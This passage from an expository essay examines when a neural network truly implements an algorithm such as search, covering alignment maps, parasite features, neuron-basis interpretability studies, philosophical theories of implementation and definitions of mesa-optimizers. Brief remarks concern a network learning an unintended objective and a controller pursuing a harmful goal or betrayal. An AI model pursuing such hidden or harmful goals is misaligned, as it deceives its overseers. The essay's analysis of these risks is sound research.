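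An experimenter who saw only this result might conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues call such a false variable a parasite feature. It combines two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that controls the output.

A formula from their proof shows how much freedom linear maps give. When we overwrite one coordinate, the base state b becomes

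b + [r · (s − b)] w,

where s is the source state. The map reads the difference between the two states along the direction r and writes it back along the direction w, and the only condition is that r · w = 1. In a rotation, r and w must be the same direction, so our example had to use one halfway between gender and number. A general linear map can read gender alone and write back any multiple of the number direction along with it.

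Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction splits the inputs cleanly into two groups, another controls the output, and the inputs within each group lie close enough together. They also prove a version for rotations, which can't magnify a difference, so the two groups must be far apart compared with how far the hidden states extend along the controlling direction.

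They then looked for parasites in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, one of which they overwrote. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, such a map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, and worked much better than a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best map made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12 times, so a rotation alone may be enough to find a parasite.

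It is implausible that English verbs agree with gender, and a run without any swap would refute the idea, because the model writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". The other main experiment tested a more plausible variable. People who add 27 and 64 carry a one from the ones column to the tens column, and an interpretability benchmark had suggested that a language model might do the same. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry of zero from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right. Rotations had failed to reveal a carry in it, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded.

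Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every map reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%. In ordinary addition, a carry never changes the total by 3, so those maps had evidently linked the carry to an unrelated direction, and the map for 10 probably had too.

They also deleted the two coordinates the map had found. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. The model hardly needed the coordinates the map had found, although the researchers acknowledge that networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

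Plotting the two coordinates led to the same conclusion. Sums with and without a carry formed two groups along one diagonal, but the model's answer changed along the other. In a plot of a genuine case, where the subject's number controls the verb's, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. These results don't rule out that Llama stores a carry nonlinearly, but they make the high score poor evidence that it does.

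Testing on new words exposed the map that had memorized names in the untrained Pythia model, but it doesn't expose parasites. In another experiment, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". A trained map made the topic of the sentence, food or entertainment, control whether the model labeled the sentence positive or negative. Even on nouns and adjectives absent from the training pairs, the swap made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other label, on average.

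### When is an intervention an illusion?

Sutter and colleagues relate their result to an earlier dispute. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) described an "interpretability illusion" involving two directions at right angles. One direction separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the other would affect the output but stays dormant in ordinary runs. Overwriting a direction between the two activates the dormant one. They argued that the resulting explanation is unfaithful to the network because it relies on a direction that later layers ignore.

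Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in the same year that this need not be a fault, since a network may store a variable along a direction that later layers use only in part. (Geiger is an author of both papers.) For example, if we give the computing network a third unit that also equals m1 but has no outgoing weight, the layer holds m1 twice. Overwriting both copies is a reasonable way to change the score of left, even though overwriting the third unit has no effect.

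Parasites don't require either direction to be ignored. In the sentiment experiment, the model may well use the topic of a sentence for other purposes. Sutter and colleagues object to connecting the two directions, because the network doesn't connect them in its normal operation. This seems a better diagnosis than the appeal to ignored directions, but it is harder to turn into a rule. They admit that causal independence is difficult to define in a deep network. They suggest two possible signs of it, that the two features are unrelated in the training data or that moving along the first direction doesn't change the effect of the second. A researcher who wants to know whether a network compares two scores can't use the first sign, because the scores and the right answer are related in the training data.

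### Single neurons

Each unit applies its rule, such as the ReLU, to its own total input. Applying the rule along rotated directions would generally compute a different function, so units are better candidates for the natural parts of a network than rotated coordinates are. A definition could therefore require each variable in the algorithm to have its own neuron or group of neurons, and forbid describing the network in rotated coordinates.

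The computing network passes with each score mapped to one neuron. The copying network passes only if a variable may be mapped to a group of neurons. If we overwrite only the copy of v1, with 0011 as the base and 1100 as the source, the layer holds 1011 and the network answers "right", but the search would find a tie and answer "left".

The table network fails even when the mapping can use groups of units, whatever numbers the network stores for "left" and "right". With 1111 as the base and 0000 as the source, the search answers "right" when its m1 is replaced with the source's. After we overwrite any group of the table's units, only the units for those two inputs can be on, and both store "left". Limiting the mapping to groups of units also rules out the parasite in the thought experiment, because an experimenter can no longer combine the inert neuron with the number direction.

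This limit may exclude much less than many researchers thought until recently. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Neurons had seemed to respond to unrelated things, which would mean that the limit excludes nearly everything of interest. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers usually responded to this problem by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list.

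The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. For example, during training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". One could call that one job that grew, or two jobs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model contributes the name "John" in two contexts with little in common, for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

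Other work compares how many neurons or features a model uses at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse as the features from sparse autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons had a single or dominant role, but some were "genuinely polysemantic", with several distinct roles.

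inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 open models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), larger models within a family needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also gives contrary evidence, from an older image network, AlexNet. It reports that explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and less interpretable than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the network's activations vary most.

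Even if nearly every neuron is readable, an algorithm's variable may not correspond to a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. A chess network might likewise represent a move's score across fifty readable neurons. Under a strict one-neuron limit, we would then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't score the move. Requiring separate physical regions would lead to a similar mistake in Sprevak's examples.

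The argument for neurons also applies to only part of a transformer. The neurons in these studies belong to its MLP blocks, small layered networks that take the hidden state as input and add their output to it. Many alignment maps apply to the hidden state itself, but no ReLU or similar function acts on each of its coordinates separately, so there is much less reason to treat those coordinates as natural parts.

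### Blocks of coordinates

A compromise would give each variable a fixed block of coordinates and let the mapping re-describe each block internally. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves that this preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks, as long as each block is re-described by a reversible function. We may then also move coordinates around, provided we keep track of which block each one came from. The paper also proves that any other reversible re-description breaks at least one of these abstractions, though it may preserve others.

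Their simplest example has two variables, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1 and each in its own block. The re-description replaces x1 with y1, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ, and keeps x2 as y2. Setting x1 to 0 now means setting y1 to y2's current value, which is no longer an ordinary intervention because the value isn't fixed.

The circuit M* matched M through a translation of this kind, which mixed D1 with D2. If D1 and D2 must stay in separate blocks, M* no longer counts as an implementation of M. The table network also fails, no matter how we divide its units. Overwriting a whole block has the same effect however we describe its contents, so blocks of units give the same results as groups of neurons.

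The theorem assumes the blocks are already defined. In the rotated AND network from earlier, each hidden unit held a mixture of the two inputs, so neither unit could serve as the block for one input. We would have to rotate the state before defining the blocks, so we would still need to decide which rotations to allow.

### Short mappings

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes comparing rival interpretations of a system by their simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the measure as the length of the shortest program that produces the computational description from the physical one. A mapping made of arbitrary assignments needs a long program. An interpretation must still be right about what would happen under other inputs. The justification is the same as in the rest of science, where people generally prefer the simpler of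 two theories that fit the same data.

The computing network's mapping to minimax is about as short as it could be, since the first unit is m1 and the second is m2. The table network's mapping is also short. We find the unit that is on, read its pattern from its incoming weights, and split the pattern into left and right. The same instructions would work in the larger game, where the table has more than a million units.

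Even the friendly search adds little to the program's length, because the program can contain the search and run it whenever the mapping requires a choice of hidden state. In general, the construction that fits any algorithm to a network should need a program not much longer than the algorithm plus some fixed instructions. A limit on program length therefore excludes fewer mappings than one might expect.

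Comparing description lengths is more useful. Describing the table network as a lookup procedure requires almost no mapping, since each unit stands for one entry, and this description is shorter than either search description. The shortest description of the copying network is a copy of the input followed by a lookup. But the algorithms being compared must have similar levels of detail, because an algorithm with no intermediate variables needs no mapping for the hidden layers. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and in a game with sixteen inputs, a different language could reverse the ranking.

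### Cheap mappings

A mapping can be a short program and still take a very long time to run. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that a mapping must not do the computation itself. If we described a waterfall as playing chess, for example, translating between chess positions and the motion of the water would be at least as hard as playing chess without the waterfall. The description has content only if the translation uses methods too weak to solve the problem alone. Computer scientists already apply this standard when they reduce one problem to another.

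We can compare the work needed to get a score from a hidden layer with the work needed to get it from the input. In the larger game, getting m1 from the input requires checking all ten outcomes on the left. We can get it from the computing network's hidden layer by reading one unit, so that layer has evidently done the scoring. In the copying network's hidden layer, we still have to check ten copied values, so the layer hasn't reduced the work.

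The mapping has to do more work for the table network. It must find which of 1,048,576 units is on and then check ten digits of that unit's pattern. Weighted sums like y1 would avoid the second step, but someone would first have to work out the scores for every unit's pattern to set the weights. The mapping for the friendly search runs the search itself. So on this test, only the computing network has computed the scores.

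I find no equally direct answer among the other limits to the question of who does the work.

The limit doesn't catch parasites, though, because a single weighted sum can read one from a hidden state. Llama's hidden state did separate sums with a carry from sums without one, and the mapping was wrong only in linking that difference to the answer. The limit tests what a layer has computed, but a researcher still has to find out whether the network uses it.

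Complexity theory usually studies how the computation required grows with input size, but a trained network has a fixed size. To apply the idea to a trained network, a researcher would have to count the operations in the mapping and compare them with the number the algorithm needs.

### Equally informative states

In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini limit which physical states a mapping may group together. Their main condition, which their 2024 book calls physical-computational equivalence, is that a physical state must carry the same information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to, "neither more nor less". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each value of each variable must also correspond to states of some part of the system, and the physical transitions must match the computational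 ones.

The rock in the morning sun fails the equivalence condition because its temperatures T and T+2 both map to 0, but the temperature also reveals whether this is the first 0 or the second. *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* (Kersten, 2026) reports that the book uses the same condition against a construction inspired by Chalmers. That construction gives only a "weak" description, which satisfies the mapping conditions but not the equivalence. A "robust" description satisfies both, and a "strong" one also requires that an agent can use the system to compute.

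Anderson and Piccinini draw the condition from physical information theory. The condition is also intuitive. If an algorithm has discarded a fact about its input, a state from which that fact can still be recovered belongs to some other process. A commentary in The Brains Blog's *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?* proposes choosing among computational descriptions by the scientific purpose they serve, rather than using one condition to settle every case.

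The computing network maps its sixteen inputs to four hidden states, one for each pair of scores. Learning that its state is (0, 0) narrows the input to the same nine possibilities as learning that both scores are 0. If all inputs are equally likely, the hidden state and the pair of scores each carry 1.62 of the input's 4 bits of information.

The table network has sixteen hidden states, so its state carries all 4 bits of the input. Nine of those states map to "both scores are 0", but each corresponds to a different input. The table network therefore fails as a search, and so does the first layer of the copying network. The table network does robustly implement a lookup procedure with a separate state for each of its sixteen entries.

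These verdicts assume that the input is part of the computation. If only later steps counted, the nine states would be equally informative, since they all lead to "left". The rock example suggests that earlier steps do count, but then the computing network also has a small problem. Its output is −1 when left has the higher score and 0 when the scores tie. Both outputs mean "left", but −1 also shows that the scores weren't tied. Replacing the output unit with ReLU(h2 − h1) fixes this, because its output is always 0 or 1.

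### Testing one pathway

Transformers are a much harder case, because they seem to keep all the information about the input in every hidden state. If the whole hidden state has to match the algorithm's state, no transformer layer can implement an algorithm that discards information. A search discards a great deal of it when it reduces a chess position to a score. The same objection would apply to an ordinary chess program, which keeps the position in memory while it evaluates a move.

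The condition can apply to a part of the system, since Anderson and Piccinini match variables to the states of subsystems. Suppose we put four units that copy the input beside the computing network's two scoring units. The whole layer has sixteen states and fails the condition, but the scoring units alone meet it. For a transformer, a researcher could pick out the units or directions that supposedly carry a score and check whether they reveal anything else about the computation.

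In practice, this would need some tolerance. A trained network can give slightly different hidden states to inputs that it treats alike, as the network that compared pairs of objects did, and an exact test would count those differences as extra information. We would have to choose how much difference to ignore, because the definition doesn't set a threshold.

The freedom to choose the pathway is a more serious problem. With unrestricted maps, we can invent a coordinate for the table network that equals m1 and contains nothing else, so the test needs to be combined with another limit. Allowing only linear maps is a natural choice, and together with the test it excludes the table that stores −7 and 1. Under the rotation we used, y1 is either −5 or −10 when m1 = 1, and −10 also implies that m2 = 1.

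No other linear map does better for that table. If the pathway depended only on m1, changing m1 from 1 to 0 would shift the output by the same amount for the inputs 1111 and 1100. Both outputs start at −7, so the two answers would still agree. But after this change, the search returns "right" for 1111 and "left" for 1100.

But a lookup table can pass this combined test if it stores the right numbers. Suppose it stores the margin m2 − m1, which is −1, 0 or 1, for each input. The table still has two groups of four units that add up to m1 and m2, and its output is now the second sum minus the first. Both sums take only the values 0 and 1, so they carry no extra information. A linear map that uses these sums as coordinates makes the table look exactly like the computing network, even though all sixteen margins were worked out in advance.

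Restricting the mapping to separate groups of neurons would still exclude this table, because the unit for 1111 belongs to both sums. Limiting the mapping's computation would also exclude it. In the larger game, reading m1 from the table would require adding up 1,024 units, which is more work than checking the ten outcomes on the left.

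## Is there a fact about which algorithm a network runs?

The table that stores margins implements a search if the mapping may be any linear map, but not if each score must have its own neurons. The table's weights are the same in both cases, so either only one of these limits on the mapping is correct, or whether the table implements a search depends on something besides the network's structure.

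### Realism about causal structure

Realists think a correct limit exists. Chalmers holds that the causal relations among a system's parts determine what it implements. Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, notes that Copeland and Godfrey-Smith, among others, would also require the mapping to use natural groups of physical states instead of arbitrary ones.

The best argument for realism is that we explain a system's behavior by saying it runs one algorithm rather than another. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop that takes time proportional to n² to sort n numbers. We explain this by saying the laptop runs selection sort, which repeatedly looks for the smallest number left. Mergesort, which sorts small groups and then merges them, would take time proportional to n log n. For a million numbers, that is roughly 20 million steps instead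 of a trillion. But if the laptop also implements mergesort under some other mapping, we can't explain its slowness by naming the algorithm it runs.

Curtis-Trudel is not persuaded that this calls for a universal limit. Philosophers have proposed causal, representational, information-theoretic and several other limits, but none is generally accepted. A realist can reply that the question may have an answer even if philosophers haven't agreed on one. But neurons and linear directions could both plausibly count as the natural parts of a network, and realists would need a reason to choose between them that doesn't already assume which networks search.

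### What the states stand for

Two machines can have the same causal structure and seem to run different algorithms. Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that writes numbers in base 10 and one in a society that uses base 13. Each machine has "115" and "20" in its registers and produces "15". In base 10 this is the correct remainder, since dividing 115 by 20 leaves 15. In base 13 the same digits stand for 187, 26 and 18, and dividing 187 by 26 leaves 5, not 18. Rescorla concludes that only the first machine runs the algorithm, because the algorithm's instructions are about numbers, not digits.

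We can reinterpret the computing network in a similar way. Suppose that 1 now stands for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one, and that a positive output means "left". With the same weights, the network then goes left when both outcomes on the right are bad and at least one on the left is good, and otherwise goes right. This is perfect play in a different game, where a friend picks the better outcome for you.

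Some philosophers, including Sprevak (2010) by Rescorla's account, conclude that a system implements a computation only if its states represent something. Rescorla disagrees with this view. An elevator can follow instructions about its doors and floors even if none of its states represents anything. For Rescorla, representation matters only when the algorithm's instructions mention what the states represent, as in an instruction to divide one number by another.

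According to Shagrir, whether a system implements a structure never depends on what its states mean, but the system computes only if those states represent something. He also holds that what they represent helps determine which of the structures the system implements counts as its computation.

On either view, what a network's states represent seems to matter to whether it is searching. To choose among candidates by scoring them against an objective, the network needs states that represent how good each candidate is.

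The main objection to using meaning to settle which algorithm a network runs is that it is circular. A network's designers decide what its inputs and outputs stand for, so they can rule out the swap we just made, but nobody decides what a hidden state stands for. Geiger, Harding and Icard draw on a common view in philosophy that an inner state often gets its meaning from its role in the system. But we can't describe that role without saying which algorithm the network runs.

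Shagrir considers a related objection, that a theory can't use computation to explain the mind if computation already involves meaning. Shagrir replies that such a theory must also explain, in non-mental terms, what the computational states represent. This reply is consistent, but a researcher looking at a hidden state would still have to explain, in those terms, what it represents.

### When does a hidden state hold a score?

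Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions from earlier work by Harding. A state R represents a property P, in the context of a task, if:

1. R carries information about P.
2. The system uses that information to perform the task.
3. R can misrepresent P.

Suppose R is a hidden state and P is the score of left. The first hidden unit of the computing network carries the information, since it equals the score on all sixteen inputs. The network also uses it in the right way, because raising the unit's value can change the choice from right to left but never from left to right. In the table network, the four units that add up to m1 carry the same information, but the network doesn't use it in the right way, since overwriting them never changes the answer.

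Geiger, Harding and Icard accept an error an experimenter causes as meeting the third condition. If we set the computing network's first unit to 1 on the input 0111, the unit represents the wrong score for left, and the network wrongly answers "left".

Errors that arise without an experimenter are harder to classify. Suppose training had left one weight too large, so that

h1 = ReLU(v1 + 2v2 − 1).

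The network then makes one mistake. On 0111, the unit holds 1, the two scores tie, and the network answers "left". We could say that the unit misrepresents the score of left. But the unit is positive exactly when v2 is 1, so we could also say that it correctly represents v2, and that the network runs an algorithm that compares v2 with the score of right. The second description matches the network perfectly and doesn't attribute any misrepresentation to the unit.

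Geiger, Harding and Icard recognize that when a network nearly implements one algorithm, it may exactly implement another that has the exceptions built in. We can call the network's mistakes misrepresentations only if we prefer the less accurate description. They suggest we might prefer it because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them. In our example, the description that uses v2 is both simpler and more accurate. But if further training would bring the weight back to 1, we have some reason to say the unit was a faulty scorer.

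The three conditions don't exclude contrived mappings either. In the circuit M*, no part of the circuit held B2, and an experimenter could change B1 only by rewiring D2. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that M* can still represent whether two shapes match, if we count the operations that make the circuit behave accordingly instead of looking for a particular set of states. If we allow operations this indirect, the table network can also represent the scores. So we can use the conditions to decide what to look for only after we have restricted the mappings.

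### Choosing a description first

Other philosophers accept the loose mappings but argue that they are a problem only for people who think running the right program is enough to have a mind. A bucket of water may map onto a program that understands English, but we don't need that program to explain anything the bucket does.

That is a good answer for buckets, but it helps less with a chess network. The network really does play chess, and either a search or a lookup table could explain its moves.

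Curtis-Trudel has a more useful version, which begins with an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. A pile of playing cards contains 52 things if we count cards and 1 if we count decks. Counting is still not trivial, because there is only one right answer once we have decided what to count. Similarly, a system implements an algorithm relative to a labelling scheme, which groups the system's physical states and assigns a label to each group. Putnam needed a new scheme for every automaton, but with one fixed scheme, we have to examine a circuit to find out whether it computes AND, and it may not.

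In interpretability research, this suggests choosing the alignment map before testing the algorithms. A researcher who trains a new map for every algorithm is doing roughly what Putnam did. If we instead keep the map that splits the table network's entries into left and right, the network passes the test for minimax and fails the one for the friendly search.

Minimax and the friendly search are competing accounts of the network's goal, unlike "52 cards" and "one deck", which are compatible answers to different questions. We therefore need a reason to prefer one scheme to another. Curtis-Trudel doubts that there is a general rule for choosing, but holds that engineers and scientists can have good reasons in particular cases. One such reason is that a scheme leads to accurate predictions in a wider range of situations, including new ones. Similarly, adding terms to a curve's formula can make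 the curve pass through every data point, but it may then predict the next point badly.

Pluralists hold that different purposes may call for different notions of computation. Shagrir, who names Chalmers among those who have asked for a more pluralistic approach, is sympathetic but warns that pluralism "cannot mean that everything goes".

*Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) instead treats implementation as a matter of degree. A system's resemblance score is the number of features it shares with a computational design, minus the number it lacks and the number of relevant extra ones. If the design's features are candidates, scores, a comparison and a choice that depends on the comparison, a full search gets 4. A program that scores and compares its moves but follows an opening book gets 3 − 1 = 2. This fits the way engineers talk about better and worse implementations. But the paper gives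 no threshold, so it doesn't settle whether a 2 is enough to call the program a search.

### Explanation as the standard

Geiger, Harding and Icard combine a permissive definition of implementation with a demanding standard for explanation. As with the circuit M*, they are inclined to accept any translation that an experimenter can use to produce the effects the algorithm predicts. They think it would be hard to ask for more than such a translation if we wanted to explain only one fixed set of inputs and outputs, for one system at one time.

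Researchers nearly always want more than that, for three reasons. They observe only a small sample of a system's behavior and want to know what it will do in other cases. They may also want to predict what it will do after further training. And most tasks are open-ended, so nobody can list every case.

Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two facial expressions match, and whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One explanation is that the child checks each pair and then compares the results. If so, and the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we would conclude that the original test did not show the general ability we thought it did.

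A true claim of implementation doesn't always support such a prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the system must also be able to fit new inputs into the same algorithm, so that two arrows affect the same internal variable as two faces did. They think this is unlikely if the mapping is foreign to how the system works. Researchers would therefore need to understand how a system learns as well as what it does now. The right limits on mappings may also differ between brains and artificial networks, or between tasks.

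### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite an experiment in which locating an algorithm's variables did help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues, including Icard, tried to predict which questions the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. The five tasks were judging whether an item's price lay between two bounds, working out who receives an object in a story, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction.

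For each task, they took a full or partial algorithm from earlier research and used rotations to find where the model stored the algorithm's variables. Then they changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, for example by replacing dollar signs with lira signs.

One method predicted whether the model would answer a new prompt correctly by copying the variable's value from the run on that prompt into runs on familiar prompts. If the resulting outputs matched what the algorithm called for, the method predicted a correct answer. The reasoning is that the model will probably answer the new prompt correctly if it processes that prompt in the usual way.

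They compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to tell correct runs from incorrect ones. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Familiar prices | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the variable into other runs | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Model's confidence, best version in each column | 0.804 | 0.631 |
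| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the located variable | 0.955 | 0.693 |

The probes were the best predictors for familiar prices but got much worse when the currency changed. Even the probe on the located variable got worse, so locating the variable wasn't enough on this task. The advantage came from testing what the variable did in other runs.

The copying method was best for eight of the ten kinds of change to the prompts, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. The clearest result came from the stories about who receives an object, where the method scored 0.997 when the names came from another language, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence. But confidence did better in one version of the instruction-following task, scoring 0.931 against 0.860.

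High interchange intervention accuracy didn't guarantee good predictions. Some locations in earlier layers had strong effects on the output but were of little use for predicting whether the model would answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes those values whether or not its final answer is right. They recommend preferring the better predictor when two locations have similar interchange accuracy.

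The experiments are good evidence that knowing a model's causal variables can help predict its success. They are weaker evidence about how to choose between algorithms, because they compared methods of predicting success and didn't test rival algorithms that fit the same familiar prompts. None of the five tasks was a search task.

### New options and a new objective

We can apply the same standard to the small networks. The computing, table and copying networks all choose correctly when every outcome is worth 0 or 1, and suitable mappings make all three implement minimax. If they really score each side by its worse outcome, they should continue to choose correctly when the outcomes have other values. Here are their choices with the same weights and some fractional outcomes:

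| Outcomes on the left | Outcomes on the right | Minimax | Computing network | Table and copying networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 | right | right | right |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7 | right | right | left |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7 | right | left | left |

The table network succeeds in the first row because the outcomes are close to the stored pattern 0011. In the second row none of its units is active, so its output is 0, which means "left". The renaming that made this network look like a search covered only the hidden states for the sixteen original inputs. We could extend it by naming the state in which every unit is 0, but the original renaming doesn't determine which name to choose, so we can't use it to predict what the network will do with the new input.

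The computing network also fails, in the third row. Its hidden units add the two outcomes and subtract 1, which gives less than the smaller outcome when both lie strictly between 0 and 1. Left therefore gets a score of 0.5 and right gets 0.4. The network still scores both sides and picks the one with the higher score, but we were wrong about how it calculates the score, and so about its objective. Someone who had watched Hubinger and colleagues' maze network only in mazes with red doors could make the same mistake.

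A second test is to change the objective by replacing the opponent with a friend in the larger game, where each side has ten outcomes of 0 or 1. We can adapt the computing network by changing the biases of its two hidden units from −9 to 0. It then picks the side with the larger total. If either side contains a 1, the side it picks contains one too, and the friend can choose that outcome.

The table network would need 1,022 new stored answers, one for each input with only 0s on the left and a mixture of 0s and 1s on the right. Correcting one answer doesn't correct the others. If a network scores its options in one place and compares them in another, we should expect it to adapt to a new objective with a fairly small change to the scoring. The mapping that turns the table into a search gives us no reason to expect this of the table network.

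Neither test is conclusive. A network might search well among familiar options but fail to recognize a new one, such as an unfamiliar currency sign. Another network might succeed in new cases by following a good general rule, without considering any alternatives.

### What depends on the observer?

The standard of explanation leaves some decisions to us, such as whether fractional outcomes are part of the game. Someone who cares only about the original sixteen inputs may have no interest in how the networks handle 0.5 and 0.7, but what the networks do with those numbers doesn't depend on what we decide.

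Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, whether a network implements an algorithm doesn't depend on the observer. Once we specify which mappings we permit, a suitable one either exists or it doesn't. Our interests affect which true claims about the network are worth making. Curtis-Trudel makes implementation relative to a choice of scheme, but agrees that there is a fact about what a system implements under a given scheme.

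Under a permissive definition, the claim that a network implements search is almost uninformative on its own. If we allow every reversible map, the claim is true even of the table network, which does badly on both tests. To tell us something about how a network will behave, a researcher has to say more than that a mapping exists.

Realists can ask why some mappings lead to good predictions and others don't. In our example, the reason is the network's causal structure. The computing network applies the same few weights to every input, while the table network has a separate unit for each input. Geiger, Harding and Icard come close to this view when they write that useful predictions are likely if the algorithm's variables are "native to how the system works". Realists would make that condition part of the definition of implementation, while Geiger, Harding and Icard make it part of their account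 of good explanation. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "implement", since on either view there is a fact about whether a network will handle new options as the proposed search would.

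## What tells search apart from stored answers and rules of thumb?

The word "search" might cover almost anything a network does. If so, the claim that a network runs search would be nearly uninformative, even if everyone agreed on which mappings to allow.

A language model ends each step by scoring every token it could write next. In the simplest setup, the program that runs the model then outputs the highest-scoring token. A reader commenting on *Searching for Searching for Search*, a post about defining search in neural networks, calls this "a kind of search". If selecting from a list by score is enough to count as search, every language model searches, and so does every image classifier that picks "cat" from a list of labels. Even a lookup table would qualify if we gave the table network one output unit for left and one for right, and had it store a 1 for the correct side and a 0 for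 the other. It would then pick the higher of two scores on every input.

The post's author replied that the output to consider is the model's whole distribution over tokens, and that a model doesn't need search to produce one distribution. That seems right, because the comparison of token scores happens after the last layer, so nothing in that pass through the network can depend on it. The model might use search in its earlier layers to determine which token should get a high score, or it might retrieve a stored answer, and the final step would be the same.

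### Hubinger's definition of an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space", guided by an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The word "internally" excludes the bottle cap and also a language model that searches only in its written answers, for example when a user asks it to list ten options, rate them and pick the best.

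The definition allows almost anything as a search space. The space may contain "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar", so a vocabulary of tokens qualifies. The definition also doesn't explain what searching is, so two people could both accept it and still disagree about whether a network searches.

The definition is restrictive mainly because it requires an explicit objective. Without that requirement, objectives would be as easy to find as Putnam's mappings. Hubinger and colleagues point out that arguably any system has a "behavioral objective", one that its behavior appears to maximize. A brick's objective could equal 1 if the brick does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. The brick would get a perfect score whatever it did, so we learn nothing about it from the score.

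It is unclear, however, what makes an objective explicit. A thermostat stores its target temperature as a setting that can be changed. The computing network has no such setting. Its weights and biases compute the worse outcome on each side, but no unit holds a description of that goal. If an explicit objective had to be a stored description, the definition would exclude the computing network and any chess program whose scoring rule is a fixed part of its code. It seems better to count a part that does the scoring as an explicit objective. But then a whole language model could be called the part that scores tokens, so the definition still needs a clearer account of searching.

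### Bottle caps, livers and missiles

Filan argues in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* against defining optimization by its effects. Under such definitions, a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap would then optimize the amount of water in the bottle. Filan admits that this counterexample isn't very compelling, since one version of the definition also requires "optimizer" to be the simplest description of the system, and "rigid object" is a simpler description of a cap.

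A liver is harder to dismiss because it is complicated. Without it, Filan would die and stop earning money, so it greatly raises Filan's bank balance. But it still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing the balance.

Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that such definitions also leave out real optimizers. The argument adapts a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility. We can illustrate it with a chess program that searches for its moves while an identical program waits to take over if the first one fails. The first program is searching, even though removing it wouldn't make the moves worse.

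Filan wanted a definition based on a system's internal details, which someone could check without running the system. In a later review of the bottle-cap post, Filan knew of no such definition.

Abram Demski thinks Hubinger and colleagues' definition may be too narrow. In *Selection vs Control*, he distinguishes two clusters of optimization processes. A selection process can try any option in a space of possibilities, get feedback on its quality, and try others before settling on one. A control process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, keeps adjusting its course in response to its sensors, but it can't fly ten routes and keep the best. It may use a simple model to predict where its target is going, but still steer by formulas instead of comparing routes.

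Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program has to play one game well, which is a control problem, and it does this by internally examining possible moves and selecting among them. Demski suspects that systems start to resemble agents somewhere before that stage. A controller could pursue a harmful goal effectively without comparing any options, but it wouldn't explicitly plan a betrayal.

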